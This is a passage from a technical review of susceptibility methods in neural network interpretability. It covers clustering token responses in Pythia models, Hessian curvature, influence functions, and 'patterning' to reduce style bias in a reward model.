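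If every way of dividing eight heads into two groups were equally likely, the chance of getting the right division of one layer would be 1 in 127. The induction circuit also appeared in the second component of three more models trained from different random starts. Sampling noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though the component accounts for only 0.39 per cent of the variance in layer 1.

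The evidence for bracket matching is weaker. Closing brackets stood out in the third component, and three of its five heads with positive loadings were already known to help predict them. But a fourth seems to specialise in verb phrases, such as those with a particle, and the patterns in the data differed more between the two layers.

A token's susceptibility depends on its context as well as its identity. In text from scientific papers, the token "to" had mostly positive susceptibilities for one head when it appeared in ordinary English sentences, and negative ones when it appeared in the typesetting command for an arrow.

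### Clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They sampled 780,000 tokens in context from 13 datasets and estimated the susceptibility of 32 components to each token. This gave a table with one row of 32 numbers per token. They standardised the columns and then subtracted the average of each row, which removes most of the response that all components share.

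To find groups, they linked each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. They then searched for sets with low conductance, meaning that only a small share of the total link strength leads out of the set. The search started from random points and repeatedly removed regions it had already explored, because the dense centre of the data would otherwise have hidden smaller clusters.

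This produced 510 clusters. One contains asterisks used as multiplication signs, and another contains asterisks used for formatting. Opening brackets in function calls are also clustered separately from those in multiple-choice questions. Other clusters group different tokens with the same role, such as the letters h, u and y as variables after a multiplication sign, or "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the examples.

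Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by decomposing the data. The probabilities of each token given each context form a matrix, whose singular vectors are patterns they call modes. A susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the network's responses to these modes, minus a constant vector. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so their vectors lie close together. But the modes of real text are unknown, so the researchers could not check which mode produced which cluster.

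They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so they used those for the larger Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the relevant token in at least 80 per cent of the sampled contexts. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 per cent) had a match. Almost all the matching features were active in less than 5 per cent of contexts from other clusters.

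The overlap suggests that two very different methods find some of the same patterns. It is weaker evidence about the mechanisms inside the network, because many clusters consist of a single token, such as a comma in a list of email addresses. A feature that detects commas could match such a cluster. A useful null model would group the same examples by token identity alone and count how many of those groups have a matching feature.

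The most informative control tests whether the posterior matters. Gordon and colleagues set nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampler and leaves a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, so the weights fluctuate equally in all directions. The observables still measure the network's losses.

| | Posterior, nβ = 3 | Plain Gaussian, nβ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
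| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Average token entropy | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

Token entropy measures how varied the tokens in a cluster are. With the Gaussian, the components also responded more alike, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters, so the posterior adds information. But random noise alone still yielded 288 clusters, so finding clusters is not evidence that the shape of the loss around the checkpoint matters.

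The size of the fluctuations may also explain part of the difference. In a direction with curvature 1,000, the Gaussian has 11 times the variance that an exact sampler would have at nβ = 3, so it disturbs the network more in directions where the loss rises steeply. A narrower Gaussian that raised the average loss by the same amount as the posterior would be a fairer comparison.

The method found fewer clusters in five larger Pythia models (31 million to 1.4 billion weights), between 241 and 358 in each. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because sampling becomes harder in larger models, because distances become noisier with more components, or because a larger model responds to more patterns at once. In the larger models' data, the original 510 sets of tokens remained much better connected than random sets, which shows some stability, but sets grouped only by token identity might pass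 the same test. Cost is a smaller obstacle at this scale. *Structural Inference* reports a cost of about $5,000 for all 384 attention heads of the largest of these models at one checkpoint.

### Changes during training

Repeating the measurements at several checkpoints shows when components begin to respond differently. *Structural Inference* did this at 29 checkpoints of the 3-million-weight model and analysed the susceptibilities to whole datasets. The first principal component again affected all heads but accounted for a smaller share of the variance, 85.78 per cent. The second separated a group of layer 1 heads that predict common word sequences, and the third included the two induction heads. These results support the earlier division of the heads using a different form of the data, but both analyses used the same network and sampler.

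*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), whose results Gordon and colleagues summarise, tracked per-token susceptibilities through training. The average responses to categories such as repeated sequences and brackets were small at first and then grew quickly. The paper maps the tokens with UMAP, an algorithm that draws high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, and colours each token by category. UMAP can create misleading clusters when its neighbourhood setting is too small, so Gordon and colleagues use their own maps only as illustrations. Results from early checkpoints also need caution because those checkpoints are far from a minimum of the loss, and the theory applies least well there.

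In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied a network that learns by trial and error to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. They replaced the loss with the regret, which is the gap between the best possible expected reward and the expected reward of the network's policy. The push was a small change in how often each starting position occurs.

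In most of the experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The network typically learned in three phases: it first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. In the first phase, the policy did not depend on the positions of the mouse or the cheese, but the susceptibilities already separated certain starting positions from the rest.

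In one such group, the mouse starts on the top row and the cheese is directly below the corner. The other group is its mirror image, with the mouse on the left edge and the cheese directly to the right of the corner. When Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training, 67 of 100 networks reached the third phase, compared with 89 of 100 when they removed other positions that did not stand out and 96 of 105 when they removed none.

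This is stronger evidence than a visual match between clusters and familiar patterns, because the measurement identified training examples whose removal changed later learning. The grid's layout suggests that these examples matter because a mouse that heads for the corner from these positions stops one step from the cheese, so a small change in its behaviour would earn a reward. Someone who knew the game might have chosen the same positions without measuring susceptibilities. The experiment supports the choice of examples but does not test the predicted size of a response.

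After the network had learned to reach the cheese from anywhere, the overall scale of the susceptibilities fell about sevenfold on average, while the network's behaviour stayed nearly constant. Elliott and colleagues take this as evidence that training continued to simplify the network's internal solution.

When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, about 79 per cent of 101 networks still treated one or two compass directions differently from the others, and those directions varied between networks. Because the task favours no direction, Elliott and colleagues call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, by analogy with a magnet that settles into one of two equivalent states.

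### From susceptibilities to decisions

Per-token susceptibilities can be combined to show which components support a decision. Let y₁ and y₂ be two possible next tokens after the same context, and let m be their logit difference. Since m = log p(y₁) − log p(y₂), it is also the loss on y₂ minus the loss on y₁. Subtracting the two susceptibilities cancels the overall loss L and leaves

χ(y₁) − χ(y₂) = Cov(φ_C, m)

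If this covariance is negative, changes to the component that harm the network overall also tend to lower m. The component's trained weights then support choosing y₁ over y₂. *Structural Inference* and Gordon and colleagues measure the response to tokens that occur in their texts, so a study of decisions would also need to measure the response to the rival token in each context. It would also need to separate the covariance from the shared term in the estimator.

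To find the data that support a decision, we can use m itself as the observable and let all the weights vary. The theorem then gives

d⟨m⟩/dh = −nβ Cov(m, ΔL)

Suppose the average of m is 2 and this slope is −10 for some dataset. A straight-line extrapolation predicts that the average will reach zero when the dataset makes up an extra 20 per cent of the mix, though the response may stop being linear well before that point. The prediction also concerns an average over nearby networks, so a separate experiment would be needed to test whether one network would change its decision after retraining.

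Neither formula gives a direction in activation space or a distance to a decision boundary. A component's susceptibility to a token is a single number averaged over many weight settings, so it can't specify a push on the residual stream, which requires a value for each coordinate. Many different pushes could change the same decision in a network with fixed weights, and the susceptibility does not distinguish between them.

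A component's susceptibility is also a poor guide to the effect of removing it. *Structural Inference* compared per-token susceptibilities with the change in loss after setting a head's output to zero, and found negligible correlation for the heads and datasets it examined. It also found no consistent relationship with the head's direct contribution to the logits. Removing a head is a large change to the activations, so there is no reason to expect its effect to match exactly that of a small change in the weights. But a researcher who wants to weaken a decision cannot assume that removing the head with the most negative susceptibility will weaken it.

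In the grid experiments, Elliott and colleagues tried to steer the network away from different compass directions by changing its activations. The directions that stood out in the susceptibilities were, on average, harder to steer away from. Susceptibilities may therefore help predict which choices will be hard to change by pushing on the activations, but finding the push itself still requires analyzing the activations.

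## Soft and stiff directions in the loss landscape

When the weights of a network fluctuate around a trained checkpoint, they move furthest in the directions where the loss rises most slowly. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes how fast the loss rises in every direction. Near a minimum, a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about

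½ δᵀHδ

A step of length ε along an eigenvector of H raises the loss by ½λε², where the eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along a stiff direction with λ = 100, but by only 0.005 along a soft direction with λ = 1.

For a model with 100 billion weights, H has 10²² entries, far too many to store. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, multiply H by a vector v without computing H. They compute the gradient at two points, one shifted slightly from the current weights along v and the other along −v, and divide the difference between the gradients by the distance between the points. They use repeated products to estimate the distribution of H's eigenvalues for language models with up to 100 billion weights.

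In trained networks, nearly all the eigenvalues are typically close to zero, and a few are much larger. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) disputes the common view that this imbalance comes from the covariance of the training data. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the imbalance from symmetries, which make many different settings of the weights equivalent. The paper also finds that almost all the eigenvalues of a large untrained network with random weights are near zero, so having many soft directions does not show that a network has learned anything.

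### Soft weights and fragile activations

A direction that is soft for the training loss barely changes the network's behaviour on the training data. It may still change decisions that the data did not pin down. Take a model with two weights and the logit difference

m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and suppose that x₂ = 0 in every training example. Training leaves the weights at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.1. The loss does not depend on w₂, so its curvature along w₂ is exactly zero. Raising w₂ to 2.5 leaves every training decision unchanged, but for a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, m falls from 1.9 to −0.5 and the decision flips.

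A small push along a fragile direction in activation space has a large effect on the output, unlike a push along a soft direction in the loss landscape. If we treat x₁ and x₂ as activations, the sensitivity of m to them is (2, 0.1). For a training input with x₁ = 1, lowering x₁ by slightly more than 1 flips the decision. The x₁ direction is fragile because w₁ is large. But w₁ is a stiff weight, since changing it alters m for all the training data.

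A direction can also be soft merely because the model is already confident. With the usual log loss, the curvature along a weight w in this model is the average of p(1 − p)(∂m/∂w)². The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model is confident, so the curvature can be small even if m responds strongly to w. The same factor has this effect in the Fisher information of the output.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) uses the undetermined directions to measure a network's uncertainty. The method finds the weight changes that leave the outputs on the training data the same to first order. These changes form the null space of the Fisher information matrix. The method then draws random changes from this space alone, with equal variance in every direction. If these changes alter the output for a new input, the training data did not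 determine that output. Miani reports state-of-the-art results for large models in matching confidence to accuracy and in detecting inputs unlike the training data.

### Networks with a physical landscape

In some learning systems, soft modes are physical properties of a material. A trainable resistor network, for example, is a set of nodes joined by resistors with adjustable conductances. When currents are applied, the node voltages settle into the pattern that minimises the dissipated power. Training adjusts the conductances until the output voltages are right. The voltages therefore correspond roughly to activations and the conductances to weights, and each set of variables has its own Hessian.

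Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic Imprints of Learned Solutions in Tunable Networks*, derived a relation between the two. They define a tuning susceptibility for each resistor i, a vector sᵢ whose entries are the voltage drops across that resistor when a unit current enters at each node in turn. Its squared length is

|sᵢ|² = Σ dᵢα²/να²

where να is the curvature of the power along voltage pattern α and dᵢα is the drop across resistor i in that pattern. Soft patterns dominate the sum because they have small να. A resistor with a large drop in a soft pattern has a strong effect on how the network responds to currents, so changing its conductance tends to raise the training cost steeply. Softness in the voltages thus produces stiffness in the conductances. For a network trained on a single input and output, the stiff curvature of the cost grows as 1/ν⁴, so halving the softest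 physical curvature multiplies it by 16.

Guzman and colleagues tested the relation in simulated networks of 300 nodes. One network learned to produce two output voltages as weighted sums of two inputs, a task with four coefficients. After training, the cost function had four stiff directions, with curvatures more than 100 times those of the rest. Physicists call a model sloppy when a few combinations of parameters matter a great deal and most hardly matter. Most of the resistors with the largest susceptibilities were involved in the stiff directions, even though the susceptibilities can be calculated without any information about the task. The match is imperfect because the stiff directions also depend on the training data. Across four kinds of task, two to ten of the 301 voltage patterns accounted for nearly all of the susceptibility.

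The susceptible resistors also conducted less well than their neighbours and acted as walls that steered the current, which showed how the networks worked. These results come from theory and simulation, but an experimenter could measure sᵢ by injecting currents and recording voltages.

The derivation also applies to spring networks, where the nodes move until the elastic energy is at a minimum. It requires a response that minimises a quantity like this energy, and Guzman and colleagues point out that artificial neural networks have no physical landscape. Software networks also have a sloppy training-cost spectrum, but the formula that predicts it from soft physical modes does not apply to them.

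### From curvature to response

For software networks, the Laplace approximation provides a link between curvature and response. It replaces the loss near a minimum with a quadratic bowl, which turns the posterior into a Gaussian. The weights then fluctuate independently along the eigenvectors of H, with variance 1/(nβλᵢ) along the i-th. If the observable φ has slope fᵢ in that direction and the change in the loss ΔL has slope gᵢ, then

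Cov(φ, ΔL) ≈ Σ fᵢgᵢ/(nβλᵢ)

The term with strength γ that holds the samples near the checkpoint changes each denominator to nβλᵢ + γ.

Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures 100 and 1, and nβ = 1. The first two rows of the table give the contributions when all slopes are 1.

| Slopes (stiff, soft) | γ | Stiff contribution | Soft contribution | Soft share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 99% |
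| 1, 1 | 10 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 91% |
| 10, 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 50% |
| 10, 1 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 9% |

When the slopes are equal, the soft direction contributes almost all of the covariance. The localising term lowers that share only to 91 per cent, but reduces the total covariance by a factor of ten.

The flattest directions need not dominate for examples like those in the training data, although Elliott and Murfet conclude from the formula that they do. If the model's probabilities match the data, the average squared slope of a single example's loss along a direction equals the curvature in that direction. Typical slopes are then 10 in the stiff direction and 1 in the soft one, as in the last two rows, which use the loss on one such example as both observable and push. The two directions contribute equally without the localising term, but the stiff direction supplies 91 per cent with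 it. Soft directions dominate only when the observable and the push depend on them more than the loss on a typical training example does.

### When the observable is the training loss

The formula gives zero when the observable is the training loss itself, as it is for the component susceptibilities in *Structural Inference*. At a minimum, the loss has no slope in any direction, so every fᵢ is zero and the response comes from second-order terms.

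One weight u is enough to show how. Let the overall loss be L = ½λu² and the loss on one token be ℓ = gu + ½cu². The slope g cancels because this bowl is symmetric, which leaves only the effect of the curvature c:

Cov(L, ℓ − L) = (c − λ)/(2λ(nβ)²)

With λ = nβ = 1, a token with curvature c = 3 has a covariance of 1 and so a susceptibility of −1. A token with c = 0 has a susceptibility of +0.5. If a third of the tokens have c = 3 and the rest have c = 0, their average curvature is 1, as it must be, and their average susceptibility is zero.

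The slope matters again if the bowl is lopsided. The weights then spread further on the shallower side, and a third derivative T adds −gT/(2λ²(nβ)²) to the covariance. Elliott and Murfet regard the structured susceptibilities in *Structural Inference* as direct evidence of such third derivatives. That seems too strong, because the two kinds of token in the example have different susceptibilities even though the bowl is symmetric.

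### Influence functions and the loss kernel

An influence function estimates how an observable would change if we retrained the network on slightly different data. Adding hΔL to the loss tilts the bowl and moves its minimum by −hgᵢ/λᵢ along each eigenvector. The observable therefore changes at the rate

−Σ fᵢgᵢ/λᵢ

The fluctuation–dissipation theorem gives the same rate if we multiply the Laplace covariance by −nβ, and the temperature cancels. In the example with unit slopes, the rate is −1.01.

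Even without flat directions, inverting the full Hessian H of a large model is impractical, so a common shortcut treats H as separate blocks, such as one per layer. Granziol and Juarev found that such approximations can produce errors as large as the quantities being estimated, even in mid-sized language models.

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate the covariance by sampling nearby weights, without inverting H. Their method works for models with billions of weights and matches the best approximations to the classical formula. It still involves some arbitrary choice, because the localising term has the same effect as adding γ/(nβ) to every curvature. With γ = 10, the predicted rate in the example shrinks in magnitude from −1.01 to −0.1.

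*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the same kind of covariance to compare inputs. The kernel lists the covariance between the losses on each pair of examples as the weights fluctuate. Two examples have a high covariance if the same weight changes worsen the predictions for both. If two tasks rely on entirely separate weights, the posterior splits into two independent parts and the covariance between their losses is zero.

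Adam and colleagues tested this with a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. The covariances were close to zero between the tasks and much larger within each task. This fits the theory, but they could not establish that the network used separate mechanisms. They had also given each task its own vocabulary, which guarantees some separation in the weights that represent the inputs.

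In an image classifier, correlations among 10,000 photographs followed a standard hierarchy of categories, with animals separate from objects and dogs grouped within the animals. The untrained network showed no such structure. The kernel can therefore suggest which inputs a network treats alike, although Adam and colleagues stress that it shows correlation, not causation.

### Strong and weak patterns in the data

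The training data also contain strong and weak patterns. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, analyse the modes of the data distribution, which are the singular vectors that Gordon and colleagues used to explain their clusters. Each mode's strength is its singular value, calculated with contexts weighted by frequency. In the simplest case, a context is always followed by the same continuation, which never follows any other context. The pair then forms a mode whose strength is the square root of the pair's frequency, so a pair that occurs once in 10,000 has strength 0.01. In a large collection of text, one strong mode connected contexts such as "in response" and "in order" with the next token "to".

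Chen and Murfet asked which modes affect the learning coefficient, a measure of a network's effective complexity. It is usually estimated as nβ times the average rise in loss when the weights fluctuate. In a quadratic bowl, each direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), so it adds ½ to the estimate whether it is soft or stiff. The localising term reduces the contribution of soft directions more than that of stiff ones. With γ = 10 in the earlier example, the stiff direction adds 0.45 and the soft one 0.05.

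Chen and Murfet proved that removing weak modes from the data barely changes the estimate if those modes hardly affect the average log-probabilities or their gradients near the checkpoint. A larger β, meaning a lower temperature, lets the estimate detect weaker modes. The insensitivity to weak modes may explain why the estimates are usable even though Chen and Murfet do not expect trained language models to be at a true minimum of the loss. The checkpoint may be close to a minimum of the loss on data that contains only the strong modes.

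The proof places a strict limit on the curvature, which must stay below γ/(nβ). Below this limit, the localising term affects the samples more than the loss does. The limit was 30 in Chen and Murfet's experiments on a language model with 6.9 billion weights. They had no curvature measurements for large transformers, but cite a value of 150 for a small image classifier. They also argue that networks are insensitive to weak modes, but did not measure this. If they are right, a decision that depends on a rare pattern may not affect the estimate.

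### Random changes to all the weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested whether a first-order calculation predicts flipped decisions when the weights change. They added random noise of size σ to every weight of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion weights, and ran it on arithmetic puzzles. They then estimated the perturbed model's logits from the gradients at the original weights and counted how many of the changes in the top-ranked token this linear estimate reproduced.

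| Noise per weight (σ) | Flips reproduced |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

Their main experiments used σ = 0.001, which moves seven billion weights a total distance of about 84. Even a change this large acts mostly through first-order shifts in the logits. The percentages cover only flips that occurred, so they do not measure how often the linear estimate predicts a flip that does not occur. The test also covers only one model and one task, and the effect of random noise may be easier to predict than that of a weight change designed to flip a decision.

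Gan and Isola found that some randomly altered copies of a model perform much better on particular tasks, and concluded that the trained weights lie among those of many specialised experts. In response, Dufour and colleagues obtained similar gains without changing the weights. They added a fixed random bias to the logits of each copy, selected the best 50 copies on a small set of problems and combined their answers by vote. This raised accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for the same procedure with altered weights. The gains from altering the weights are therefore not evidence that better solutions lie nearby in weight space.

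### Where the quadratic picture fails

The quadratic approximation is wrong along the many directions that have almost no curvature. If the loss rises as v⁴ along a direction v, the Laplace formula gives an infinite variance. The true variance is about 0.34/√(nβ), which falls more slowly than 1/(nβ) as nβ grows. Such a direction adds ¼ to the learning coefficient, instead of the ½ that a quadratic direction adds. Covariances are still well defined, but they can't be calculated from the curvature. If the checkpoint is not at a minimum, some curvatures may also be negative, and the Gaussian exists only if γ is large enough to outweigh them.

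The set of equally good weights can also be curved. Suppose that the output depends only on the product w₁w₂, which should equal 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the loss unchanged to second order. But further along this soft direction, the product falls to 0.75 at (1.5, 0.5) and to zero at (2, 0), because the direction is straight and the set of good weights curves away from it. The Laplace approximation is known to tend to fit the data poorly, which Miani attributes to this kind of misalignment.

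Finally, curvature depends on how we scale the weights. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Dividing its incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Along an incoming weight, however, every slope grows tenfold and the curvature grows a hundredfold, so a soft direction with λ = 1 becomes a stiff one with λ = 100. Without the localising term, these changes cancel in the covariance. With the term, the direction's contribution to the covariance rises from 0.09 to 0.91 when nβ = 1, γ = 10 and the original slopes are 1.

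## Retraining experiments that test predicted responses

A posterior susceptibility predicts how an average over nearby weights would respond to a small change in the training data. The strictest test is to make that change, retrain the network and see whether the predicted response occurs.

The linear datamodeling score is a standard test of this kind in research on influence functions. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes it from 100 copies of GPT-2, each trained on a different half of a text collection. The method under test predicts each copy's loss on a passage by adding up the estimated effects of the texts that copy was trained on. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. Most retraining experiments with susceptibilities are less demanding, because researchers choose one change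 to the data and check only whether the network changes in the intended direction.

### Inverting the response matrix

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a desired change inside the network and calculate which data should produce it. Let dμ be the list of changes in the posterior averages of the observables, and dh the list of changes in the weight of each training example. Apart from a constant factor, linear response gives

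dμ = χ dh

where the response matrix χ now has one row per observable and one column per example. There are far more examples than observables, so many reweightings would produce the same dμ. The pseudoinverse χ† selects the smallest of them:

dh = χ† dμ

Suppose an observable has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to the weights of two examples. Increasing the first weight by 0.33 and leaving the second unchanged would raise the observable by 1. The pseudoinverse instead increases the weights by 0.12 and 0.16. As a vector, this change has length 0.2, the shortest that gives the same result.

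With several observables, the singular value decomposition splits χ into modes, each of which links one pattern in the data to one pattern in the observables. The pseudoinverse divides by each mode's singular value. Producing one unit of change therefore takes half a unit of the data pattern for a mode with singular value 2, but ten units for a mode with singular value 0.1. As a result, sampling noise in a small singular value can distort the whole reweighting. Elliott and Murfet warn that the pseudoinverse of an estimated matrix can be a poor estimate of the true one. They replace the factor 1/σ for each singular value σ with σ/(σ² + λ). With λ = 0.01, this reduces the weak mode's factor from 10 to 5 and hardly changes the strong mode's.

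The method also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the posterior. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis with some supporting evidence, not a theorem.

### Speeding up and blocking the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first experimented with the small language model from *Structural Inference*, in which the second principal component of the susceptibilities separates the induction circuit from the other heads. When the target is this pattern alone, the pseudoinverse reduces to reweighting tokens by their score on the component. They gave tokens with strongly negative scores, mostly repeated sequences, a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss, and kept tokens with positive scores at a weight of 1. They trained four models with each of these settings.

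With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the susceptibilities to repeated sequences were about a tenth of their normal size. Weights of 2 and 4 made the circuit form earlier. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. As a side effect, removing the tokens also changed the susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. The normally weighted model had the lowest loss on the original data.

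The circuit responded in the predicted direction, but that direction was not hard to predict. An induction circuit is useful only for repeated sequences, so anyone who knew this would expect it not to form without them. Comparing the susceptibilities with a rule that simply reweights repeated word pairs would show how much they contribute. Such a rule would also take far less computation, because the susceptibilities for this experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model.

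### Selecting between two solutions of a bracket task

In the second experiment, transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. The training data follow a design by Li and colleagues and leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in a wrong order, such as ")(". A model can therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. Accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which rule a model has learned, because a model that only counts wrongly accepts them.

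When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the simpler one, which has the lower learning coefficient. With n examples, a difference of Δλ in the coefficient multiplies the odds by about n^Δλ, so even a small difference matters when n is large. Wang and Murfet tried to change these odds by making one solution more complex. In the simplest case, the pseudoinverse weights each example by the difference between its susceptibilities under the two solutions.

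Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 sequences in 30 trained models and compared the three clearest examples of each solution. Two types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and adding more of them should make the nesting solution more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of one kind and, counting from the start, closing brackets outnumber opening ones for at least as much of the sequence as opening ones outnumber closing ones. Adding more of these should make the counting solution more complex. They generated new sequences of each type, replaced some of the incorrect sequences in the training data with them, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

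| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | Towards counting | 0.004 |
| More almost equal sequences | Towards nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction. In the first, all 100 models learned to count. Both rules classify every added sequence the same way, so the new data did not reveal which rule was right.

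The second shift was predicted to happen because the almost equal sequences would raise the learning coefficient of the counting solution. Instead, the coefficients of both solutions fell, and the balance moved towards nesting only because the nesting solution's fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation. They had removed 67 per cent of the original incorrect sequences to make room for the new ones.

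They also used the susceptibilities only to identify types of sequence and did not apply the calculated weights, so the experiment tests the sign of the difference and not its size. The result can also be explained without the theory. An almost equal sequence is hard to reject by counting, because the totals differ by only two, but easy to reject by its order, which goes wrong early. In an almost nested sequence, the order goes wrong only at the end. A control group of other sequences whose totals differ by two would show how much the choice of type matters.

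### Reducing style bias in a reward model

In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, applied the method to a reward model with nine billion weights. A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train language models. It learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. The loss on a pair is −log p, where p is the probability of choosing the preferred response. p depends on the difference between the two scores in the same way that the probability of choosing one of two tokens depends on their logit difference at T = 1.

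Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted responses. In open datasets, people chose the longer response in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs, and training amplifies this imbalance. The benchmark RM-Bench measures the bias by presenting the same responses in plainer and more elaborate styles. A reward model built from Gemma 2 9B scored the better response higher in 87.6 per cent of Easy comparisons, where the better response has the more elaborate style, 70.6 per cent of Normal ones, where the styles match, and 42.4 per cent of Hard ones, where the worse response has the more elaborate style.

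The three observables were the average losses on Easy, Normal and Hard. The target was to change them in the proportions +2, −1 and −2. Each of the 74,508 training pairs then received the weight

ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ†dμ)ⱼ

where α sets the strength of the intervention. Wang, Donoway and Murfet chose the target and α by trying several combinations. For the 5.3 per cent of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. The table shows the change in accuracy after retraining, in percentage points. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark of reward models.

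| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, 3 observables | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| The same, with 2,112 weights reset to 1 | −10.9 | +0.1 | +14.6 | −1.4 |
| Patterning, 15 observables | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Weights based on length alone (one run) | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |
| SteerRM, on a different reward model | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | Not reported |

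With three observables, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly, so the model relied less on style without becoming better at judging content. The gap disappeared for general chat but stayed at about 44 points for code.

The worst side effect was a 44.1-point drop in accuracy on Easy comparisons with prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. In these comparisons, the better response answers the question and the worse one refuses. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected that the cause was the low weight on 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred an answer to a refusal less than half as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained. This is good evidence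 that most of the drop came from down-weighting these pairs. With 15 observables, one for each combination of subject and difficulty, patterning reduced the drop to 1.7 points but hurt performance on RewardBench 2 more.

The simplest alternative to patterning is to reduce the weight of pairs in which people preferred the longer response. This overcorrected so much that the model became more accurate on Hard than on Easy. But this was a harsh test of the rule, because a length difference of one standard deviation changed a pair's weight by about 2.5, more than four times the standard deviation of patterning's weights. If the effects grew in proportion to strength, a weaker version with the same gain on Hard as patterning would lose about 17 points on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2, compared with patterning's losses of 14 and 1.5 in the same run. Patterning's advantage over a well-tuned length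 rule may therefore be modest, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge that they did not tune the rule.

SteerRM suppresses features related to formatting while the reward model runs, and needs no retraining. It raised accuracy on Hard by up to 10.3 points, or 13.2 when its developers selected the features using examples from RM-Bench. Patterning required about 2,000 hours on B200 processors to estimate the susceptibilities, followed by a full training run for each target. The resulting weights can be reused within a model family. They raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Collecting better data has had a much larger effect. A Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on 26 million curated pairs, reached 86.5 per cent on Hard.

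These experiments don't test the predicted size of the response. At the strength the researchers used, the linear formula predicts that the average loss on Hard will fall by about 2, but random guessing gives a loss of only 0.69. Wang, Donoway and Murfet conclude that linear response gives a useful direction, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. Even the direction was only partly right, since the target included a lower loss on Normal and accuracy there did not improve. The researchers also used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

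### Choosing training data for a physical system

In November 2026, Hitchcock and colleagues used susceptibilities to predict which conditions make a feature of the data most informative. Their data came from a percolation model, in which each site on a 16 by 16 grid is occupied with probability h. They kept only grids with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million weights learned to predict the sites one at a time, with h as one of its inputs. The training data mixed values of h from 0.35 to 0.6.

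In this system h plays the role of the magnetic field. A small increase dh changes the probability of a grid, in relative terms, by

(K − ⟨K⟩)dh/(h(1 − h))

where K is the number of occupied sites. The average loss therefore changes at the rate Cov(K, ℓ)/(h(1 − h)), where ℓ is the loss on one grid and the covariance runs over grids. The susceptibility is minus the posterior covariance between this rate and the observable, which was the average loss at the same h.

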